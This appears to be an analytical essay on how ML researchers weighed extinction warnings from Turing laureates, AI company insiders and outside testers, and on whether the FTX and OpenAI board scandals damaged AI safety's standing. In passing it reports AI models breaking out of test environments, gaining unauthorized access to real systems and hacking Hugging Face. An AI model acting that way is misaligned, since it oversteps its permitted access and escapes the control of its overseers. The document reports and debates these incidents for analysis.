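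Anonymous surveys showed little change, which is consistent with the laureates mainly making an existing belief safe to voice, but also with their making no difference at all. To distinguish between these explanations, a survey would have had to ask researchers before and after May 2023 whether they discussed the risk with colleagues and how many colleagues they thought were worried. No survey appears to have done that. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, told ABC News when the statement was released that it proved "the real people actually working on this technology" took the threat seriously. Leahy was an advocate himself, but he was describing the effect the organizers wanted.

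### Laureates who disagree

A skeptical researcher could still find a Turing Award winner to agree with. LeCun's objections to Yudkowsky applied equally to Hinton. In an interview for the podcast that Owen describes in *AI's existential risks*, Bengio said that people exaggerate his split with LeCun. He thought they both accepted that an existential threat was possible, but disagreed about how soon it might come and whether industry could contain it. LeCun might dispute this description of his views, since he has flatly rejected fears of extinction. Bengio also suggested that executives like LeCun, who was then at Meta, had an incentive to play down the risk.

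Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for their work in the field. Barto signed the extinction statement. In a 2023 talk, Sutton said that people should "prepare for, but not fear" a future in which AI succeeds humanity, which he considered inevitable. LeCun, by contrast, expects people to stay in charge. A better forecast could bring LeCun and Hinton closer together, but Sutton also disagrees about what is worth preserving.

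Dissent like this can cancel much of what a famous endorsement adds. Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and thinks any laureate would endorse it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Two independent endorsements would raise the listener's confidence to 50%. A third laureate then rejects the claim, which the listener thinks a laureate would do with probability 0.4 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. That halves the odds, so the listener's confidence should fall to 33%. If the two endorsers had influenced each other so much that their endorsements counted as one, the final figure would be only 14%. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who reacted to the same events, so their endorsements should count for somewhere between one and two independent ones.

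### Is a great researcher a good forecaster?

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a LessWrong essay, asks how much weight the views of the three deep learning laureates deserve. The author's friend was unmoved by the alignment community's arguments until Hinton spoke up in May 2023, and the author thinks the friend then changed his mind too much.

The pioneers have one forecasting success. They stayed with neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when few others believed in them. But the essay argues that they were right partly for the wrong reason, since they chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, which probably isn't why the networks work so well. They also failed to predict the rapid progress of recent years. The essay concludes that their views on AI risk deserve more weight than most people's, but that no individual's views deserve much,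 because nobody has the kind of expertise on AI risk that physicists had on the atomic bomb.

Hinton's record of predictions is mixed. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Five years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists, and Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly.

ML researchers in general struggle with this kind of question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when this would be true of every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should have been similar, but the first group's combined forecast was 2047 and the second's was 2116.

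The laureates' opinions still have value because they know a great deal about what neural networks can learn. That is one premise of the argument, and the one Ng and Etzioni had dismissed most strongly. The laureates have no special knowledge of how companies and governments would behave, or of what goals a superintelligent system would have. Changing their minds after being surprised shows that they respond to evidence, but also that two of the best-informed people in the field had misjudged its pace.

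### From the Nobel Prize to 2026

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and used the attention to repeat that AI systems might eventually take control. The prize may have impressed politicians and journalists more than ML researchers, who already knew his work was important.

Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 with the backing of about 30 countries. It sets out the evidence and where experts disagree, so a skeptic can use it without accepting Bengio's conclusions. In October 2025 Bengio and Hinton signed a statement that asked for much more than the 2023 one. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The other signatories included Russell, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, so ML researchers who judged the statement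 by its signatories could have been reacting to very different people.

No study seems to have measured how ML researchers responded to any of these. AI Impacts surveyed them again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in its October 2025 survey FAQ.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, a year after the extinction statement. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question about what worried researchers most about AI, discussed in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and only 3% gave priority to existential risks. A laureate's signature on the statement evidently hadn't made extinction most researchers' main concern. But someone can put the chance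 of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. With a response rate of about 4% and no earlier round to compare with, the survey can't show whether opinions had changed.

By 2026 the laureates were publicly backing people who had once been little known. That September, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field had backed Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Two months later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This suggests that researchers' opinions had moved, since in the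 2023 AI Impacts survey only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress.

The size of the change is uncertain because the two surveys had different questions and different respondents. Its cause is even less certain, because AI improved enormously during those three years while Hinton and Bengio said much the same things as before.

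## Are warnings from AI company staff believed?

In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Someone who works on such a system may know things that even Hinton and Bengio don't. But that person probably owns part of the company and gains if investors believe the system is extraordinary. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

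Insiders seem more expert because they have access to unreleased systems, but less trustworthy because they have a financial interest. Listeners may suspect that staff exaggerate the danger for profit, or that they sincerely believe in it only because everyone they work with does. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished these two suspicions in their experiments on persuasion. Staff who give up money address the suspicion about profit, but listeners may still think their beliefs come from their colleagues.

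### Executives

In October 2023, five months after the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, Andrew Ng accused the biggest technology companies of spreading fear to shut down competition. According to Business Insider, he believed they hoped the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" would lead to strict regulation. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he argued that large companies can afford licenses and burdensome reports more easily than new ones, so such rules would "pull up the ladder" behind the companies already at the top.

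LeCun made the same charge, known as *regulatory capture*, and feared that rules meant to prevent extinction would end open-source AI. Business Insider also quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, who said Big Tech was using a "quasi-religious ideology" to promote its products. Her charge is partly about marketing, so it doesn't depend on new laws. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are really saying their work deserves unprecedented investment. Investors don't seem to mind the warnings. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, called the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish".

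The usual reply is that the executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. So they didn't invent the worry to sell products, though they could still have found it useful for that later.

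Defenders also point out that the heads of most of the largest technology companies have dismissed or played down the risk of extinction, which would be odd if talking about it were good for business. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development while Nvidia's chief executive wanted developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). But a startup that must raise billions to build a single product has more reason to make its work sound momentous than a company that already sells chips across the industry.

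The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the capture theory neatly either. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, but OpenAI opposed a California safety bill the next year, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. This shift is hard to explain as an attempt to win a licensing monopoly, but it doesn't make his earlier warnings look more sincere. Altman's financial interest is also less direct than most people assume, since Fortune (2026) reported that he owned no equity in OpenAI, though he still had power and a reputation to protect.

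Geoffrey Hinton told Ng that his own departure from Google didn't fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping the companies. If LeCun is right, a sincere warning can still serve the companies, but that doesn't make it less likely to be true.

Ng also granted that some of the people warning about AI were sincere. He rejected the content of the warning too, writing that he saw no plausible path to extinction and giving a rough estimate of one:

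0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

Ng's estimate combines the chance that a leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, the chance that no other system raises the alarm or stops it, and the chance that it gains the means to succeed. Ng called the estimate hypothetical, and it is probably much too low, because a system capable enough to attempt this would also be unusually good at avoiding detection and acquiring weapons. Ng based the first number partly on the idea that advanced systems already knew they should obey the law. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

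In 2023 LeCun had mainly accused the companies of scheming, but he later seemed to think Amodei believed his own warnings. In an interview with Forlini (2026), published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called Amodei "completely deluded" and said the executives' warnings were the worst marketing campaign imaginable. LeCun had his own AI company by then, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, so both men have an interest in light regulation.

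### Researchers who still work there

Safety researchers inside the companies have less control over what the public hears. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The former employee said the review also influenced which projects people started, because people don't want to spend months on work the company won't release.

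He added that the bar for claims about how good AI would be was "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides. If so, OpenAI's reviewers weren't trying to spread fear, and a worrying paper that passed their review deserves more trust than a reassuring one. But this is one anonymous person's account of one company. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, made a similar complaint about its economic research, which he thought was turning into advocacy.

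Social media has let some researchers bypass this process. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two senior colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic and had introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who led another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were.

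Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to ML researchers' median answer about losing control of AI in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. But Hubinger made a much stronger claim, because the survey question had no ten-year deadline and also covered disempowerment.

Marks's observation contrasts with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the longest-serving ML researchers were less worried than the rest. Senior staff at Anthropic may be more worried because they have seen more of its systems. But the company was founded by people who already feared AI, and they hold many of its senior jobs.

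### Kokotajlo, Leike and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, is the best-known case of a researcher risking money to speak. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing the company. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Getahun wrote in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that employees who refused to sign could have lost equity they had already earned.

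Kokotajlo refused, even though TIME put the equity at about $2 million and he thought it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Altman then said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed the provision had existed. The refusal therefore seems to have cost Kokotajlo much less than he expected, but what matters for judging his sincerity is that he was prepared to lose the money.

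Kokotajlo was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined OpenAI, so he could say that he had lost trust in the company but couldn't freely publish what he had seen there. ML researchers would have had to take much of his judgment on trust. The exit agreements also made other former employees' silence hard to interpret, since it could have meant either that they were content or that they had signed an agreement.

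Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent systems, resigned that same month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike was an established ML researcher and was well placed to know how OpenAI allocated its effort. But he soon joined Anthropic, a direct competitor. The move let him condemn OpenAI without giving up a career at a leading AI company, though it doesn't make his criticism false.

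In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels failed. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name.

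Three well-known researchers, Bengio, Hinton and Russell, endorsed the letter, while some of its signatories felt unable to give their names. The letter was mostly about free speech at work and mentioned extinction as one risk among several, so a researcher who thought the risk of extinction absurd could still have supported every demand.

By Kokotajlo's count in Fortune (2024), nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left by August 2024. Those who left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and Collin Burns, who had worked with Gates on the reading study.

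### Warnings since 2025

Steven Adler, who had led work on dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left a senior safety job at Anthropic, warning that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow down automated AI development. The 2024 letter had thirteen signatories. The larger group is harder to punish, and perhaps also harder to dismiss as a few disgruntled individuals.

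Coxon's resignation that September attracted far more attention than any of these. He was 27 and had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race. Within a week his thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

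*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. By contrast, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

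### Did the sacrifice persuade ML researchers?

Nobody seems to have measured whether people believe warnings from AI company staff, so the evidence is a handful of published reactions. The TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha said that Coxon differed from executives who talk about risk because he had made a professional sacrifice for his judgment, according to a Chinese summary of the discussion, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

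Nathan Lambert, an ML researcher who trains language models, also thought Coxon was sincere. But in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he mentions the support of established researchers who knew Coxon, not the lost equity. Coxon's sincerity did not change Lambert's estimate of the danger. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He also says staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment. He admits that many of them have repeatedly been right about AI's progress, but he expects AI to speed up its own development much less than they do.

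Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, reacted similarly. In *Two dire warnings* (2026), he calls Coxon's thread a plausible firsthand account of dangerous thinking inside the companies, but thinks it exaggerates what AI will do soon.

Both men separated two claims that Coxon had made together: that people at Anthropic believe AI might kill everyone, and that those people are right. Hubinger and Marks could confirm the first, and Lambert accepts that many there do believe it. A sacrifice is much weaker evidence for the second claim than for the first. For example, suppose a listener gives the danger a 10% chance of being real. Suppose also that insiders who believe in the danger always warn about it, and that half of those who don't believe in it give the same warning to help the company, unless they have given up their shares.

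| Insider who issues the warning | Chance they would believe it if it were true | Chance they would believe it if it were false | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns shares | 60% | 20% | 13% |
| Gave up the shares | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Gave up the shares, but comes from a company where almost everyone believes it | 95% | 80% | 12% |

In the second row, the sacrifice makes the warning much more persuasive. In the third, the listener is certain the insider is sincere but still learns almost nothing, because the insider would probably have believed in the danger anyway. Lambert seems to see company staff roughly as the third row describes, so an employee who joined as a skeptic and left frightened should persuade him more than Coxon did.

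The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that his sacrifice made him more convincing. Leike had been far more senior, and Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up most of his family's wealth. Lambert attributes the audience's size to timing. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and its models had solved a famous problem in mathematics, so many more people were ready to pay attention.

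### Outside testers

AI companies still do much of the testing of their own models, and no survey appears to have asked academics how much they trust the results. The closest evidence is from 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 ML researchers which organizations they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. They had high trust in scientific and international organizations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Facebook. The survey predates ChatGPT and measured trust in companies' intentions rather than in their safety reports.

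Some prominent scientists have rejected Anthropic's claim to be the careful company. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Nobel and Turing Award winners signed a statement in November 2026 calling Anthropic unsafe. Beff Jezos, a leader of a movement that wants AI to advance faster, also signed it. People could sign and still believe Anthropic's warnings, since someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has an especially good reason to doubt a company building it.

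Outside testers can reduce some of this distrust. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, doesn't take payment from the companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits from them. It has also published results that disappoint believers in rapid progress, and a willingness to report such results makes an organization more believable when it later reports something alarming. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, though they had expected to be faster. Skeptics cited the result widely.

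The UK AI Security Institute is a government body and doesn't sell shares, so it was willing to publish criticism of evidence that many of its colleagues in AI safety found persuasive. Christopher Summerfield, who was a research director there, led the paper comparing research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators examine its work.

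These testers are more independent of the companies in funding than in staffing. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired from organizations linked to effective altruism, according to Transformer. The UK institute has also recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An ML researcher who thinks company staff are sincere but live in a bubble could suspect that the testers live in the same one. Both organizations also depend on the companies for access to unreleased models.

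Even when outsiders can confirm that something happened, researchers may disagree about what it means. The victim of the Hugging Face hack was an independent witness, and LeCun doesn't deny that the hack happened. He says that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, in badly built enclosures, and that better engineering would have prevented it. Marks cites the same kind of incident as a reason for concern, because nobody had asked the models to break into real companies.

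## Did the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis damage AI safety's standing?

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have misused billions of dollars of customers' money. He was a major funder of AI safety. A year later OpenAI's board, which included two directors with ties to effective altruism, fired Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

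Neither event gave ML researchers new evidence about how neural networks behave. If they thought less of AI safety afterward, that would be *reputational contagion*, in which people or ideas lose standing because of a link to a discredited person or organization. This happens in science. In 2015 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined more than 1,100 retracted papers and found that after a retraction, scientists cited earlier papers on closely related topics 5 to 10% less. Bankman-Fried's link to AI safety was less direct, since he funded some of the research but did not produce it.

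The FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis could have cost safety researchers money, made the public think worse of EA, or made ML researchers take AI safety less seriously. Any of these harms could happen without the others. For example, a researcher who loses a grant can be as respected as before.

### The lost money

Bankman-Fried said he had gone into finance because of "earning to give", the EA idea of taking a highly paid job to donate more. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) reports that his FTX Future Fund had pledged $160 million that year to causes that included a lot of AI safety research, and had promised as much as $1 billion a year. Some of the money went to prizes at NeurIPS and similar conferences, including prizes for spotting dangerous emergent behavior in neural networks, so it could reach researchers who had never heard of EA.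 Bankman-Fried also led a $580 million investment in Anthropic.

When FTX failed, the people running the fund resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honor most of its grants. Some groups gave back money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, for instance, returned $1.25 million. But Anthropic kept the money it got from Bankman-Fried because he had bought shares in the company, which FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold at a large profit.

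FTX's collapse was a real financial loss for AI safety, especially if its fund would have kept its promise of $1 billion a year. The field survived with support from other donors, including Coefficient Giving, but it depended on fewer funders than before.

Kahn also worried that talented students might stay away from AI safety if effective altruism fell into disrepute. He noted that a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and MIRI were effective altruists or shared the movement's view of AI.

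### What EA's own members thought

In December 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research group close to EA, and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 1,312 members of the movement. On average, members rated their satisfaction with the EA community about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before FTX's collapse. Memory is unreliable, but these questions were part of an annual survey that had started before the news broke, and satisfaction fell over the course of that survey among both more and less involved members.

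About 31% had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. Only 25% said the crisis had made them concerned about EA's principles. Members who prioritized long-term dangers like AI were less concerned than those who prioritized problems like global poverty. These figures may understate the damage, because anyone who had already left in disgust was unlikely to fill in the survey.

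A year later, average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10, compared with 6.99 shortly after the collapse, according to Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024). In the same survey, 41% agreed that EA had a vacuum of leadership. The OpenAI crisis came only weeks before the follow-up, which therefore can't separate its effects from those of FTX.

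Some measures of behavior fell much further than satisfaction did. About 70% fewer people made new pledges through Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to charity, in 2023 than in 2022. But 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice group that steers many people toward AI safety, saw no comparable drop in its numbers. The movement may therefore have lost donors without AI safety losing many recruits.

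### What the public thought

Rethink Priorities later ran two large surveys of American adults, described in *Pulse 2024* and in a Rethink Priorities report on the following year:

| | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 4,890 | about 5,600 |
| Positive about EA, among those who knew what it was | 51–70% | 65–70% |
| Negative about EA, among those who knew what it was | 22–38% | 20–28% |
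| Positive about EA's ideas, among those who had never heard of it | 64% | 57% |
| Had heard of FTX | 19% | 16% |

The ranges depend on how well someone had to describe EA to count as knowing what it was. By either standard, at most 1 or 2% of adults knew in 2025, so the ratings came from roughly 50 to 110 people, and the apparent improvement since 2024 could easily be chance.

People who knew about both EA and FTX rated EA about a point lower than those who knew only about EA. FTX may well be the reason, but people who know about FTX probably follow technology news closely, so they may have seen other criticisms of EA.

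Both surveys came long after the collapse, so they can't show how much opinion had changed. Polls of the American public taken shortly before and after the collapse found no overall drop in sentiment toward EA among people who had heard of it. In interviews that winter, only 13 of 233 university students who had come across EA mentioned FTX or its founder.

ML researchers probably paid more attention than the average American, and were more likely to have a colleague who had lost a grant. In the 2025 survey, awareness of EA was higher among men, people aged 25 to 45, and those with more education and income, which describes much of the field. In 2023 a commenter on an EA forum suggested polling ML researchers about the movement, but nobody appears to have done it.

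### Firing Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission of building AI that benefits humanity rather than to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of its six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Within three days, more than 95% of the staff had threatened to quit. On November 21, Altman and the company agreed that he would return.

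Toner and McCauley were the board members with links to EA. According to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and her employer at the time, a Georgetown University research center, had started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an EA charity. An OpenAI spokesman said that no board member was an effective altruist, but The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* rejected this because McCauley and Toner held positions at EA-linked organizations.

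Many commentators blamed effective altruism (EA) for the OpenAI board crisis. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quotes Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if the firing of Sam Altman was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want AI to slow down.) The Wall Street Journal's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (2023) presented the firing as a sign of EA's influence and Altman's return as a sign of its limits. In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Casey Newton wrote that the directors had been right to worry about how companies develop AI, but that AI safety people now looked like "laughingstocks".

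The board's silence made this story easy to believe. Sutskever told employees that removing Altman had been necessary to ensure that OpenAI's technology benefited all of humanity, and some of them concluded that the company had been moving too fast for the board. OpenAI's chief operating officer and its new interim chief executive both denied that safety was the reason, but neither gave a convincing alternative explanation. The newsletter Understanding AI assumed that the directors thought they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI.

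### What the board's reasons turned out to be

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Sam Altman's firing. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct hadn't required his removal.

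Toner and McCauley disagreed with the last point. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

More detail emerged in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior leaders had brought their own concerns to the board (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also said that after the firing, directors heard that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were telling employees by phone that there had been "an evil coup". Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*,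 2026).

All of these witnesses had something to defend. But the old directors and the board that replaced them had opposite interests, and both said the firing was about trust, which is fairly strong evidence that it was not an EA coup.

Safety may still have been relevant. Directors can't oversee a dangerous technology if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about it, and McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely said that it didn't need one. The directors could have cared a great deal about AI risk and still had an ordinary reason to fire Altman.

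Jaan Tallinn, who had put millions of dollars into AI startups and nonprofits linked to EA, said instead that the crisis had shown that voluntary governance schemes motivated by EA were fragile, and that the world shouldn't rely on them. A researcher could agree with him and think much less of nonprofit boards without changing their mind about whether AI is dangerous.

### Did ML researchers lose respect for AI safety?

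The staff revolt looks like the clearest evidence of harm, but it doesn't necessarily show that staff had turned against AI safety. Hundreds of people at one of the world's leading AI companies, many of them ML researchers, took Altman's side against the directors. They were also protecting their jobs and their stakes in a company that investors valued at up to $90 billion. Three days after voting to fire Altman, Sutskever signed the staff letter threatening to quit, so a person could sign it and still worry about AI.

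Evidence from outside OpenAI mostly suggests that AI safety did not lose standing. In the AI Impacts surveys, more ML researchers thought Russell's alignment problem was worth working on in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022. If the FTX collapse reduced their interest, something else more than made up for it. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI released it 19 days after the bankruptcy. The surveys don't cover the effect of the OpenAI crisis, which began the month after the second survey.

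The Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement of May 2023, had received $6.5 million from FTX the year before. The connection didn't stop Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others from signing, perhaps because they didn't know about the money or didn't care.

ML conferences also kept accepting safety research. ICLR accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* in January 2024, two months after the OpenAI crisis. That July, ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability and gave one of its best-paper awards to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which tests whether a weaker judge can get at the truth by listening to two stronger systems argue. These successes are better evidence about the standing of technical safety research than about the standing of the people who warn of catastrophe, because conference reviewers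 aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper and can admire an experiment on debate without believing that AI could cause extinction.

ML researchers who complain about the safety community seldom mention FTX or the OpenAI board crisis. Krueger attributed LessWrong's poor reputation to its arguments, and Saphra compared the community to a religion. Transformer's long article on why academics distrust AI safety mentions neither event. Either the scandals mattered less to academics than older complaints did, or their effect had faded by 2025.

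The simplest explanation is that most researchers never connected these events with technical work. Someone deciding whether to study how a language model stores facts has no reason to think about a cryptocurrency fraud. The connection matters more when people have to take a speaker's judgment on trust, as with an effective altruist's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Many of effective altruism's best-known figures had misjudged Bankman-Fried, which could reasonably make a listener trust their judgment of people a little less, but is less clearly a reason to doubt their judgment of neural networks.

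### The field grew anyway

Kahn's fear about students hasn't obviously come true. Applications to the MATS training program rose about twentyfold in the three years to 2025, and *MATS fellow selection* (2026) records about 2,200 applicants for some 120 places in the summer of 2026. ML as a whole grew much more slowly, with NeurIPS submissions rising about 27% a year between 2021 and 2026, or roughly doubling every three years.

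Growth doesn't prove that the scandals were harmless, because nobody knows how fast the field would have grown without them. Suppose that applications to MATS would otherwise have risen thirtyfold. Then the scandals cost the program a third of its applicants,

1 − 20/30 = 1/3

and yet its organizers would still have seen spectacular growth. Several things could have hidden a loss on that scale. ChatGPT made the subject seem urgent, and AI jobs became some of the best paid in the world. MATS also had money to expand, since, as Ryan Kidd wrote on its behalf, Coefficient Giving funds it well. Applicants are also the wrong people to ask about the damage, because anyone whom the scandals put off wouldn't have applied.

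One rough estimate of how the field would have grown without the two scandals is a 2022 projection based on its earlier growth. The projection for 2025 was 484 full-time technical AI safety workers, and the actual number was about 620. The field outgrew its earlier trend despite both scandals, but the projection did not include the effect of ChatGPT, and the later count may have included organizations that the earlier one missed.

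A better test would compare AI safety with a neighboring subject that has no link to EA, such as fairness in ML. ChatGPT drew attention to both. If the number of safety papers had grown more slowly after November 2022 than the earlier relationship between the two subjects would predict, reputational damage from FTX's collapse would be a plausible reason. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

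### "Doomer" and "effective altruist" as insults

The political attacks of 2025 and 2026 came from people with far more power than Armstrong or the newspapers. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reports his claim that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States. That gap is weak evidence for his claim, because the two countries differ in many other ways that could affect attitudes to new technology, and almost no American adults know what effective altruism is.

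Three months later Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism" in a post reproduced in *Department of War*. He also announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from doing business with it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, another senior Pentagon official called Dario Amodei a liar with a "God-complex".

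Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the talks had broken down over those two exceptions alone. A person can object to mass surveillance without having heard of EA or worried about extinction, so Hegseth was applying the label to far more people than the movement's members.

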